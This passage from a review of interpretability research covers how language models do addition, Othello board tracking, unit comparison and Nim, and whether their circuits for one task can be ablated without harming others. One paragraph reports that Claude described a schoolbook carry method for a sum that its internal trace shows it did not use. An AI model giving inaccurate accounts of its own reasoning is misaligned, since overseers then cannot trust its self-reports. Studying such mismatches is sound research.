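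The researchers examined the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effects, about 1 per cent of the total. With all other neurons fixed at their average values, GPT-J still solved 80 per cent of the problems. The input to each of these neurons rose and fell in waves as *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* changed, mostly with the same four periods as the helix. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly three quarters of the performance it had with the real ones.

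They could not find out how the model combines the two helices into one. Adding two angles *x* and *y* requires something like the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which involves multiplication. They suspect that the model uses such identities, but the evidence shows only that the two helices go in and the right one comes out, not the step in between that would make the method a clock.

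The account also fits Llama3.1-8B less well. The helix for *a* + *b* had a weaker causal effect there, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified method. One reason they give is that some of the neuron patterns charted in the bag study look unlike anything they found in GPT-J.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also used a smaller range of numbers, with operands from 0 to 99, whereas the bag study went up to 300. In GPT-J, the representation changes abruptly at 100, so a clean mechanism for two-digit numbers may not extend to 226. The prompts differed too. With an added instruction to output only a number, Pythia-6.9B got 77 per cent of the two-digit sums right, compared with 30 per cent of additions in the bag study. The studies may disagree partly because Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the models on an easier task with better prompts.

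### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around a circle of twelve months. When the researchers patched the internal state from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Conversely, patching from the August question into a sum made it output 14, or sometimes 114.

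The mistaken answer 114 is consistent with a model that represents numbers as positions on circles. A circle with period 100 has the same position for 14 and 114, so such a model would need another signal to tell them apart. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the signal is missing because calendar questions never involve sums in the hundreds.

They traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer. Zeroing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Zeroing all the other neurons in the layer, while leaving the other layers intact, cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron in a group adds an arrow to a plane in the running state, and the sum of these arrows points to the right position on the circle.

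These neurons may also supply the multiplication that was missing from the account of GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers computes two values from the running state and multiplies them. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one value for each number. In one neuron, for example, the first value responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. On ordinary sums, which matter most for the dispute, the two numbers are less clearly separated because both values mix information from both.

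### Size and last digit

Several studies find a simpler structure, in which some parts of the network estimate the size of the answer and others work out its last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examines GPT-2 XL after further training on sums, which raised its accuracy to 99.7 per cent. The model's provisional answer in the middle layers was often within 10 of the right one but rarely exact, and later layers corrected it. For 15 + 93, one MLP layer raised the logits of all even numbers, including the correct answer, 108.

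To test the division, they filtered waves out of the network. Slow waves, with long periods, describe approximate size, and fast waves describe remainders.

| Waves removed | From | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.7 |
| Slow | MLP layers | 35.9 |
| Slow | attention layers | 99.1 |
| Fast | MLP layers | 98.1 |
| Fast | attention layers | 78.4 |
| Fast | both | 27.1 |

The errors matched the theory. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. The results for fast waves also matter for anyone who wants to remove a mechanism from a model, because they show that a part can matter even when removing it alone has little effect. Removing fast waves from the MLP layers alone barely lowers accuracy, but removing them there after they have been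 removed from the attention layers lowers it from 78 to 27 per cent.

Baeumel and colleagues point to a similar division in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one pathway combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to estimate a sum near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to retrieve the sum's last digit, 5, from what is in effect a memorised addition table. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

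Claude uses the same lookup outside plain sums. In citations of the journal *Polymer*, the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 belongs to 1995. Replacing the internal signal for "6 + 9" with the one for "9 + 9" changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the schoolbook method, including the carry, but the trace contains no such step. The trace comes from a substitute network that matches Claude's output in only about half of cases, so it may leave out other processes.

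Each pathway is a heuristic because it doesn't give the sum by itself, but together they can amount to an algorithm. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so an exact last digit and an estimate that is always off by less than 5 determine every sum correctly. Whether Claude has an algorithm for addition therefore depends on how reliable the estimate is over the whole range, and one example isn't enough to judge that.

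### Digits and tokens

The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B come closer to the schoolbook method, but they don't seem to handle carries. The researchers repeated their swap on 347 + 231 = 578, this time replacing the activity of the units neurons with their activity on 347 + 415 = 762, where the units carry into the tens. If the units neurons also passed on the carry, the answer should have become 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the carry probably depends on other parts of the network.

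Gemma 2 9B works differently because it reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. While it prepares the first digit of a three-digit answer, most neurons in the late layers respond to the hundreds. A group of neurons that responds to the tens appears briefly, but no such group appears for the units. Baeumel and colleagues infer that the model computes the digit it needs and checks the column to its right for a possible carry. If so, Gemma has a step that connects one column to the next, as the schoolbook method does.

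How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects whether circles form. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers only on addition. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens, the models developed clear circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. When every number fitted into a single token, the internal structure varied with the random starting point and the training method. They argue that each three-digit token of a long answer is a sum with the thousands dropped, which forces the model to work with remainders, while single-token sums can be solved in other ways.

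The same paper gives a reason to treat Fourier waves as weak evidence for a clock. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 turned up everywhere in models trained on ordinary text, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training data. An LSTM, an older type of network, had stronger waves than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a simple classifier could read the last digit from the transformer's number vectors and did no better than chance on the LSTM's. The case for a clock depends on the experiments that measured how changing the waves affected the answer.

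### The same neuron under two descriptions

The activation chart of a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 shows diagonal stripes, ten apart. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a modulo heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe the same stripes as a wave in *a* + *b* with period 10. A neuron with period 100 produces one or two broad diagonal bands, which look like a range heuristic.

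The final step is also similar under both descriptions. Suppose the model has correctly turned all four circles to 85, and each adds to a candidate's logit according to how closely their positions agree. With equal weights, which are invented for illustration, the scores are:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
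| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 90 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The circles work independently, and the answer depends on the sum of their contributions, as in a bag of heuristics. The clock is more orderly because, at an earlier step, groups of neurons jointly compute a position that is correct for every pair of operands.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of digit circuits. One neuron in their hundreds-digit group responds to results from 900 to 999, that is, to a 9 in the hundreds place. Another, in the units-digit group, responds to even results. This is still a hypothesis, because they inspected only a small selection of neurons by eye. It would explain how two research groups could look at similar neurons and disagree about whether the model is organised.

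Nikankin and colleagues had already replied to the earlier Fourier work by Zhou and colleagues. They accept the Fourier features but call them "only a partial view", because many other features also contribute to arithmetic, as do heuristics that rely on the Fourier features. They add that Zhou and colleagues had trained their model further on addition, which could have made its method more orderly. The reply has held up reasonably well for operations other than addition, which the helix explains less fully. Some of the labels in the bag study also don't fit a clock based on tens. For instance, one neuron responds to subtractions whose results are divisible by 8, and none of the periods that Feucht and colleagues found is 8. Such neurons should be tested more strictly, since the original matching allowed many exceptions.

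For addition of small numbers, I would put more weight on the orderly account than on the claim that the rules are unrelated.

The groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B share a task, and the neurons within each group must combine correctly to give a position on the circle. A set of unrelated rules would not need this coordination.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Errors seem worth examining, because a model that adds with a clock should make characteristic errors. In the table above, the runner-up to 85 is 10 away from it. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, its answer is exactly 10 too low in 46 per cent of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28 per cent. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether failed carries caused these errors. If they did, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they weren't. The researchers instead attribute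 the errors to the last step, where the logits peak at every tenth number.

But a bag of heuristics would produce the same errors. If a model has reliable heuristics for the last digit and looser ones for the range, its most likely wrong answers will also be off by 10. A better test would compare different sums with the same answer, such as 47 + 38 and 60 + 25. A model that uses the clock algorithm should treat both alike once it has formed the helix for 85. Heuristics that respond to particular operands could boost the correct answer strongly for one sum and weakly for the other. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics that fail to respond to some of the problems they should cover, which suggests this kind of unevenness.

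Adding longer numbers is another test, since people who know how to add can add numbers of any length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* reports a discouraging result.

The 2026 paper reports that accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in training, despite better internal information about remainders. This counts against a general method for addition, but not against a clock that works within a limited range. The paper also notes that the model may fail on longer numbers because it can't represent them, not because of how it adds.

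The most direct test is to replace the network's calculation with the proposed one and check whether it still answers correctly. The fitted waves in GPT-J come closest to passing, with about three quarters of the performance of the real neuron inputs. But the formula for each neuron has 27 adjustable numbers, or about 124,000 across the 4,587 neurons. That description is hardly more compact than a long list of heuristics. A convincing demonstration would derive the neurons' behaviour from a few shared rotations and include the step that combines the two helices.

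The dispute matters for removal. If the rules are unrelated, an engineer could remove one and harm mainly the sums it applies to, but if they belong to a clock, removing one distorts a position that many sums depend on. In a test on questions about months, Feucht and colleagues zeroed just two of their 28 neurons, one that responds to odd sums and one that responds to even sums. The model's predictions shifted from the correct answers towards neighbouring ones of the wrong parity, so two neurons that look like simple rules about odd and even numbers also help the model answer questions about months.

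## Games and comparisons in which the correct rule is known

Wrong answers could not settle the dispute over addition, because a clock algorithm and a bag of heuristics would both tend to produce answers that are off by ten. Researchers can run a clearer test when they can write down the correct rule and a likely heuristic, then choose inputs on which the two disagree. Suppose a model has to say whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. If it picks the larger number, it will wrongly answer 110 cm. If it picks the larger unit, it will correctly answer 1.2 m, but it would also wrongly choose 1.2 m over 130 cm. Only a model that combines number and unit properly gets both questions right.

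Researchers can only recognise heuristics that they have thought of, so the better studies also look inside the model.

### OthelloGPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's tiles between the new tile and another of the player's own. The trapped tiles then change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million weights, trained on sequences of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Its input is only a list of the squares played, without the board or the rules, yet over 99 per cent of its predictions are legal.

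Earlier researchers found that a simple classifier could read the state of almost every square from the model's running state. When they edited the running state to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the new board. This became the standard evidence that a network trained on sequences can learn a world model. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data.

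These experiments left open how the model works out the board, and how it gets from the board to the legal moves. To find out, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) examined single neurons in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. When a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in layer 1 shifts the model's representation of the board towards B4, C4 and D4 belonging to that player. A neuron in layer 0 switches off the layer 1 neuron when B4 is empty.

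The rule is a reasonable guess, since a player who moves to A4 may well have captured the tiles next to it. But the move may have captured tiles only along a diagonal, leaving the row unchanged. Because the neuron ignores the colours of B4 and C4, it sometimes shifts the model's estimate of the board in the wrong direction, and later layers have to correct it. The neuron's rule also applies only to this one place, although the real rule of Othello is the same everywhere on the board. The model's estimate of many squares swings back and forth over the first five layers, as one would expect if it combined many unreliable rules.

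The rules for legal moves are more exact. In total, 1,036 patterns of tiles can make a move legal, with 15 to 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that detect groups of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Single-move neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75 per cent of all the patterns at that standard. Ablating such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move in question by an average of 1.5 per cent and hardly affected other moves. Ablation in the last layer raised the probability by 15 per cent, so the neurons there normally lower it. The researchers suggest that this evens out the probabilities, because the training data made all legal moves equally likely.

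Their best guess was that the model has only a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also has a compact algorithm. They had traced very few rules in full. Their working note on the A4 rule, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, presents it as a natural hypothesis that the model has many such rules.

Later work supports part of this. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained over 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then chose two patterns for each square, such as a diagonal and a row, and zeroed the neurons that matched one of them. The probability of the move to that square fell by 5.7 percentage points in positions with the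 targeted pattern and by 3.1 points in positions with the other. In 71 per cent of positions with the targeted pattern, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability. Deleting the neurons for one pattern would therefore only partly remove the model's use of that pattern, and would damage its use of the other about half as much.

The rules for flipping tiles did worse when tested. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) set every neuron to its average activation except those that matched the flipping rules relevant to a given move. If the rules were enough, the tiles should still have flipped in the model's internal board. In most layers, the result was no better than with every neuron averaged. Maar calls this mild evidence against the heuristics account, because the test covered only one family of rules and a bug was not ruled out. Maar also found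 attention heads that copy a tile's colour from earlier moves, which is a more general mechanism than a rule about four squares.

### What became of the world model

Many inaccurate local rules can together produce an accurate representation of the board, so the heuristics do not refute the earlier claim. Evidence for that representation has also grown. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Chawla and colleagues trained single networks on two versions of the game with different rules. Directions that represented the board in one version could edit it in the other almost as effectively as that version's own directions, so the network had not built a separate representation for each version.

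Singh and colleagues tested whether OthelloGPT has a second copy of the board. They removed the directions that a classifier uses to read the board and trained a new classifier on what remained. The new classifier was right 33 per cent of the time, which is chance when a square can be empty, the current player's or the opponent's. The local rules thus seem to share one linear representation of the board. Lin and colleagues add that the model may not produce this representation by applying the rules of Othello.

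In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model uses its representation of the board for anything except legal moves. They assigned every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained models briefly on a few examples, and checked whether the models gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71. When they trained a model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged, so it had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task.

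The same paper reports a similar failure in physics. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. The model was then trained further to predict gravitational forces. The formulas that best described its answers differed between five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. Both experiments measure what a model learns from new examples, so they can't show that it lacks a representation, but they show that success on the original task is weak evidence that the model has learned a rule that carries over to other tasks.

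### 110 centimetres or 1.2 metres

OthelloGPT learned only Othello, but Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied general language models in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. The models had to name the larger of two quantities in five settings: metric lengths, imperial lengths, metric masses, and mixtures of metric and imperial units for length and for mass.

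The correct answer depends on a single number, the margin:

margin = (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂)

Here *r* is the number in front of the unit and *s* is the unit's size. The left quantity is larger if the margin is above zero. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the numbers is 1.96 and the difference between those of the units is −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly longer.

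All the models did well when the margin was large and badly when it was close to zero. A model that converted units correctly but imprecisely would also fail on close comparisons, so this pattern alone isn't evidence of heuristics. Sasaki and colleagues therefore fitted simple linear formulas to 20,000 comparisons to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer to the other, and tested the formulas on 5,000 new comparisons. The table gives the share of variation explained (R²) for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Near the boundary" means a margin of at most 0.2 either way, where the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

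| Basis of the prediction | All comparisons | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences in number and unit | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Whether those differences pass certain thresholds | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| Only which side has the larger number and which the larger unit | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The 0.022 for the true margin is weaker evidence against correct conversion than it looks. A straight line fitted to all the comparisons is nearly flat around zero, so it would predict little there even for a model that always chose correctly and with equal confidence. The 0.763 in the last row is better evidence. When two metric lengths are close but in different units, the larger number always goes with the smaller unit, and either length may be the longer one. A model that converted correctly would not favour one side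 because of its unit, but Qwen3-4B-Base did so consistently enough for two crude cues to predict most of its preferences.

The researchers tested whether the model uses these cues by changing its running state. They used distributed alignment search, which learns which directions in the running state correspond to a chosen variable. They assigned 512 directions to the difference in number and 512 to the difference in unit, then replaced each set with its values from another prompt. For example, the number difference could be 2, taken from "500 cm or 5 cm", and the unit difference −5, taken from "3 cm or 3 km". The sum is −3, so the model should now choose the quantity on the right, whatever the original question was.

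The model's answer matched the prediction more often with these two variables than with three alternatives, including the two lengths on a common scale. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where the model has all the information it needs. But all three alternatives also beat chance, so the running state contains some information about each of them. Sasaki and colleagues caution that the method tests only linear directions and does not identify the circuit that makes the comparison.

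The intervention also can't distinguish a crude method from an exact one. Its predictions come from adding the two differences and checking the sign, which is the correct rule, so a model that applied this rule exactly would also pass. The intervention supports the choice of variables, but the claim that the model handles them crudely rests on the errors and the fitted formulas. The paper concludes only that heuristics explain the behaviour better than exact conversion alone.

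### Coarser versions of the winning rule in Nim

In a simple form of Nim, players take turns removing one to five objects from a pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of six, so a player facing 20 objects should take 2. A model might learn only part of this rule, namely that the number to take is even when the pile is even. With a pile of 20, it would then guess between 2 and 4 and be right half the time, compared with one time in five for a random move.

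A partial rule of this kind merges several remainders into one group. Villani, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics*, used these rules to study how language models learn Nim. Because the possible partial rules follow from the mathematics of remainders, the researchers could list them in advance and recognise one when a model's performance plateaued during training. They could also install a chosen heuristic, or steer the model away from it, by changing the curriculum (which examples the model sees and when).

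This suggests that someone who wants a model without a particular heuristic could choose training examples to avoid it, instead of deleting it afterwards. It also shows that a model can learn a heuristic on the way to learning the exact rule. Removing the heuristic at that stage might leave the model with nothing better, or might allow it to learn the full rule, and we can't tell which from the existence of plateaus.

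Nim is harder to learn gradually when there are several piles and players can take any number of objects from one pile. The winning strategy is to write the pile sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, with a single 1 in the middle column, so the winning move is to take 2 from the pile of 3. One more object in any pile can change the answer, so a rule that covers only some of the piles is of little use. *Impartial Games* (2022) found that AlphaZero-style programs, which learn by playing against themselves, failed to discover the strategy even on boards small enough for them to meet many positions repeatedly. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) proposes also showing the network the previous position. If every column in that position had an even number of 1s, the network only has to identify what the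 last move changed and make the columns even again, which is a more local task.

### One clean algorithm in small networks

Small networks can also learn an exact rule in full. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. Long after it had memorised those, it reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the rest, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

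The researchers worked out the algorithm from the weights. The network turns the two inputs, *a* and *b*, into sines and cosines at a few frequencies *w*, and combines them using the angle-addition identities for sine and cosine. It then gives each candidate answer *c* a logit made up of terms cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). The terms all peak at the right answer and largely cancel out elsewhere. Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for this "clock" algorithm in language models, but could not find its multiplication step in GPT-J.

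The evidence for the algorithm is much more complete here. The network relies almost entirely on five frequencies. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula with a single frequency, and replacing them with their formulas had no effect on accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else cut the network's remaining error (the loss) by 70 per cent.

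That last result is the best case for deleting unwanted material while keeping a capability. The general method and the leftovers of memorisation lay in different directions, so the leftovers could be removed without harm. Training had already removed most of what the network memorised. Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases: memorisation for the first 1,400 passes through the data, formation of the general circuit until about 9,400, and cleanup until about 14,000. The sudden improvement on new sums came during cleanup, as the network shed what it had memorised.

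### Conditions that favour a rule or a bag

Cleanup depended on weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights during training. The general circuit solved every sum with smaller weights than memorisation needed, so the penalty favoured it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never reached the general solution. With enough examples, the networks learned to solve new sums at the same time as the ones they were trained on. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that, in related tasks, training on a smaller share of the possible examples makes the transition to a general solution slower and harder, especially when the formula is complicated.

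The task may matter more than the type of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images. In modular addition, one short formula covers every input. Othello also has the same rule everywhere, but the network must apply it to 64 squares at once, in a fixed number of layers. A reader commenting on the post by Lin and colleagues points out that a person updates the board after each move, but a transformer can't feed its finished board for one move into the early layers for the next. A collection of partly reliable rules may be close to the best that this design allows. Lin and colleagues raise another possibility, that the network is so large for its task that it has room for thousands of special cases.

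Training also favours heuristics that work in most cases. When a model compares quantities, two crude cues are enough except in close cases, and few sentences in ordinary text depend on whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m. A model that uses the cues therefore makes few errors that training could correct. Such explanations are plausible, but they come from comparing studies that differ in model size, data and task at the same time.

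A model can be trained on correct answers for every position and still not learn the general rule. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small language models on noughts and crosses by rewarding legal and optimal moves. The best one scored 73 per cent when the prompt described the board in words, but 44 per cent when the prompt showed the same board drawn in characters. Rotating or reflecting a board rotates or reflects its best moves in the same way, but the models chose matching moves only 57 per cent of the time. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since many positions have several equally good moves. Training strengthened the best model's internal representation of the stage of the game, but its representations of strategic features such as forced wins stayed weak.

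### What toy tasks leave open

Removing memorisation does no harm to a network that only adds modulo 113. In a language model, the parts that memorise may also serve other tasks, so removing them could do harm. Nanda and colleagues say that larger models use larger and more numerous circuits, and that analysing one simple task took them a great deal of manual work. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) assumes that only two families of circuits matter for modular addition, one that memorises and one that generalises, but nobody has grounds to assume this of a model trained on the internet.

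Failures of small networks are also a poor guide to what large models can do. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), language models playing Nim won 68 to 100 per cent of their games against a search program. The program often made mistakes, but the stronger models won nearly every game, including those in which the program could have forced a win.

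Those results don't show how the models chose their moves. They may have calculated the binary columns in writing, recalled the strategy from their training data, or relied on simpler rules that were good enough against a weak opponent. To tell these apart, researchers would have to choose positions in which the simpler rules lead to a losing move. Sasaki and colleagues point out that when a model reasons at length, the relevant information may be spread over many written tokens, so it is unclear where to intervene.

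## Cross-task ablation and audits of single neurons

Researchers have ablated the circuit for one task and tested the model on others to find out how often parts of a language model serve more than one task. Other researchers have examined individual neurons to see how many functions each has. In the autumn of 2026, that work led to a public dispute about how neatly language models are organized internally.

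### Six tasks in the same models

Most studies of circuits test whether a circuit is necessary for a behaviour or sufficient to reproduce it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, add two tests. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of the task. It is specific if it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

Li and Subramani studied six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, choosing which of two names completes a sentence, copying a colour from the prompt to answer a multiple-choice question, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without training to follow instructions, and Qwen3 4B. They looked for coarse circuits made of "components" (attention heads and whole MLP layers) and fine circuits made of single MLP neurons. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to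 350,208 neurons.

Patching every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs per example, so the study used two attribution methods that estimate all the effects together. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) takes the difference in a part's activity between a normal prompt and an altered one and multiplies it by the gradient, which is how steeply the model's score for the answer changes with that activity. It averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total attribution constant from layer to layer.

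For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers kept the tenth of the parts with the highest scores. The task's circuit then consists of every part that appears in at least half of these example circuits. They measured consistency as

reuse = average over examples *i* of |*S* ∩ *C*ᵢ| / |*C*ᵢ|

where *C*ᵢ is the circuit for example *i*, *S* is the circuit for the task, and the bars count parts. If an example's circuit has 100 parts and 80 of them belong to the task's circuit, reuse for that example is 80 per cent.

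To measure specificity, they zeroed each circuit in turn and tested the model on 200 new problems from every task. For a task *A*,

specificity gap = Δ(*A*, *A*) − average over other tasks *B* of Δ(*A*, *B*)

where Δ(*A*, *B*) is the number of percentage points by which accuracy on *A* falls when the circuit for *B* is off. Suppose zeroing the addition circuit costs 60 points of accuracy on addition, while zeroing the other five circuits costs an average of 45. The gap is then 15 points. An engineer would rather know how much the deletion of one circuit harms the other tasks, but averaged over all six tasks the two comparisons give the same figure, because both subtract the average of the mismatched pairs from the average of the matched ones.

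| Parts | Attribution method | Median reuse (per cent) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 26.8 |

Most of the components that matter for one sum also matter for other sums, but zeroing them hurts addition only slightly more than zeroing the components that matter for science questions. By contrast, zeroing the neurons that matter for a task hurts it far more than zeroing those that matter for another task, but very few of the neurons that matter for one example also matter for most other examples of the same task.

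### Why whole layers look unspecific

The result for components is partly due to how coarse they are. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers and 208 attention heads, and a circuit for one example contains about 23 of these 234 components. In the two Gemma models, more than 90 per cent of the components in the EAP-IG circuits are MLP layers. Two circuits that each include about 20 of the 26 MLP layers must share most of them, whatever the tasks are. Removing that many layers will probably make the model fail at everything, so a gap near zero is almost guaranteed.

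The RelP circuits are better evidence, because they overlap less and still have a gap of only 5.4 points.

Li and Subramani also found that in Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components. Fourteen are MLP layers, which is half of the model's MLP layers, and the other three are attention heads. One head mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to the relevant words in every task.

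Two tasks may share components only because every task needs them, not because the tasks use the same algorithm. Earlier researchers had treated shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani cite a study of GPT-2 Medium in which the circuit for choosing a name shared 78 per cent of its attention heads with a circuit for naming the colours of objects. But addition and science questions also share components, and nobody would expect those to use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani add that such reuse need not be a defect, since general-purpose components may let a model handle new tasks.

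### How specific the neurons are

The neuron circuits for whole tasks are small. In a model with 229,376 neurons, the circuit for one example contains about 22,900. Reuse is 3.9 per cent, so on average about 900 of these belong to the task's circuit. Each neuron in the task's circuit appears in at least half of the examples, so the task's circuit contains between about 900 and 1,800 neurons, less than 1 per cent of the total.

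Zeroing so few neurons still greatly reduces accuracy. Li and Subramani compared it with zeroing the same number of random neurons. For neurons that appear in at least half of the examples, the extra loss was about 51 per cent of the intact model's accuracy. When they included only neurons that appear in at least 85 per cent of the examples, the extra loss fell to between 5 and 19 per cent, because hardly any neurons met that threshold.

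If a model worked by many narrow heuristics, we would expect low reuse. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 should matter for 226 − 68 but not for 226 − 26. Li and Subramani did not test this explanation. Noise could also lower reuse, because a list of the 22,900 highest-scoring neurons may include many that matter very little and are ranked mostly by noise. But this is unlikely to fully explain the result, since reuse stayed low even when they kept only the top 1 per cent for each example.

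Choosing between two names is an exception, because zeroing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The neurons that the attribution methods picked out were therefore not necessary. Earlier researchers explained this behaviour in GPT-2 small with attention heads alone, which may be why a circuit made only of MLP neurons does not capture it.

The gaps of 27 to 29 points also come from comparing tasks that have little in common. The neuron circuits for most pairs of tasks hardly overlapped, but those for the easy and hard science questions did overlap. Nikankin and colleagues found that arithmetic operations also share many neurons. A set of neurons that is specific to addition when compared with science questions can therefore be much less specific when compared with subtraction.

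### Addition as an exception

Even when two circuits overlap heavily, each has some components that the other lacks, and an engineer might hope to delete only those. Li and Subramani tested this for every pair of tasks by zeroing the shared and exclusive components separately. They counted only components that appeared in the circuit for every example.

For five of the six tasks, the shared components mattered most. Ablating the components exclusive to one task harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more, and for three tasks the exclusive components were barely necessary. Li and Subramani suspect that the attribution method identified some of them by mistake and that others contribute to the task but cannot support it alone.

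Zeroing the components exclusive to addition removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent of the accuracy on the other tasks. Addition is the clearest case of a task with its own components, and most of the evidence about heuristics comes from arithmetic, so generalising from that evidence might make other abilities seem easier to remove than they are. Even for addition, losing a quarter of the accuracy on other tasks would be a poor result for an edit aimed only at that ability.

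### The circuit depends on the method

Both attribution methods show the contrast between components and neurons, but they often identify different parts as important. For the same example, their rankings of components had an average correlation of only 0.36. The circuits they found for the same task had an average overlap (shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit) of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Component circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered component circuits more than changing the task did.

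*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that a task has a single circuit to delete. It tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that more than one group could be sufficient for the same answer. Zeroing neurons also gave completely different results from replacing the same neurons' activity with activity from other inputs.

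Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros. Their finding that neurons are more specific than components is therefore better supported than any particular list of neurons.

### Neurons and learned features

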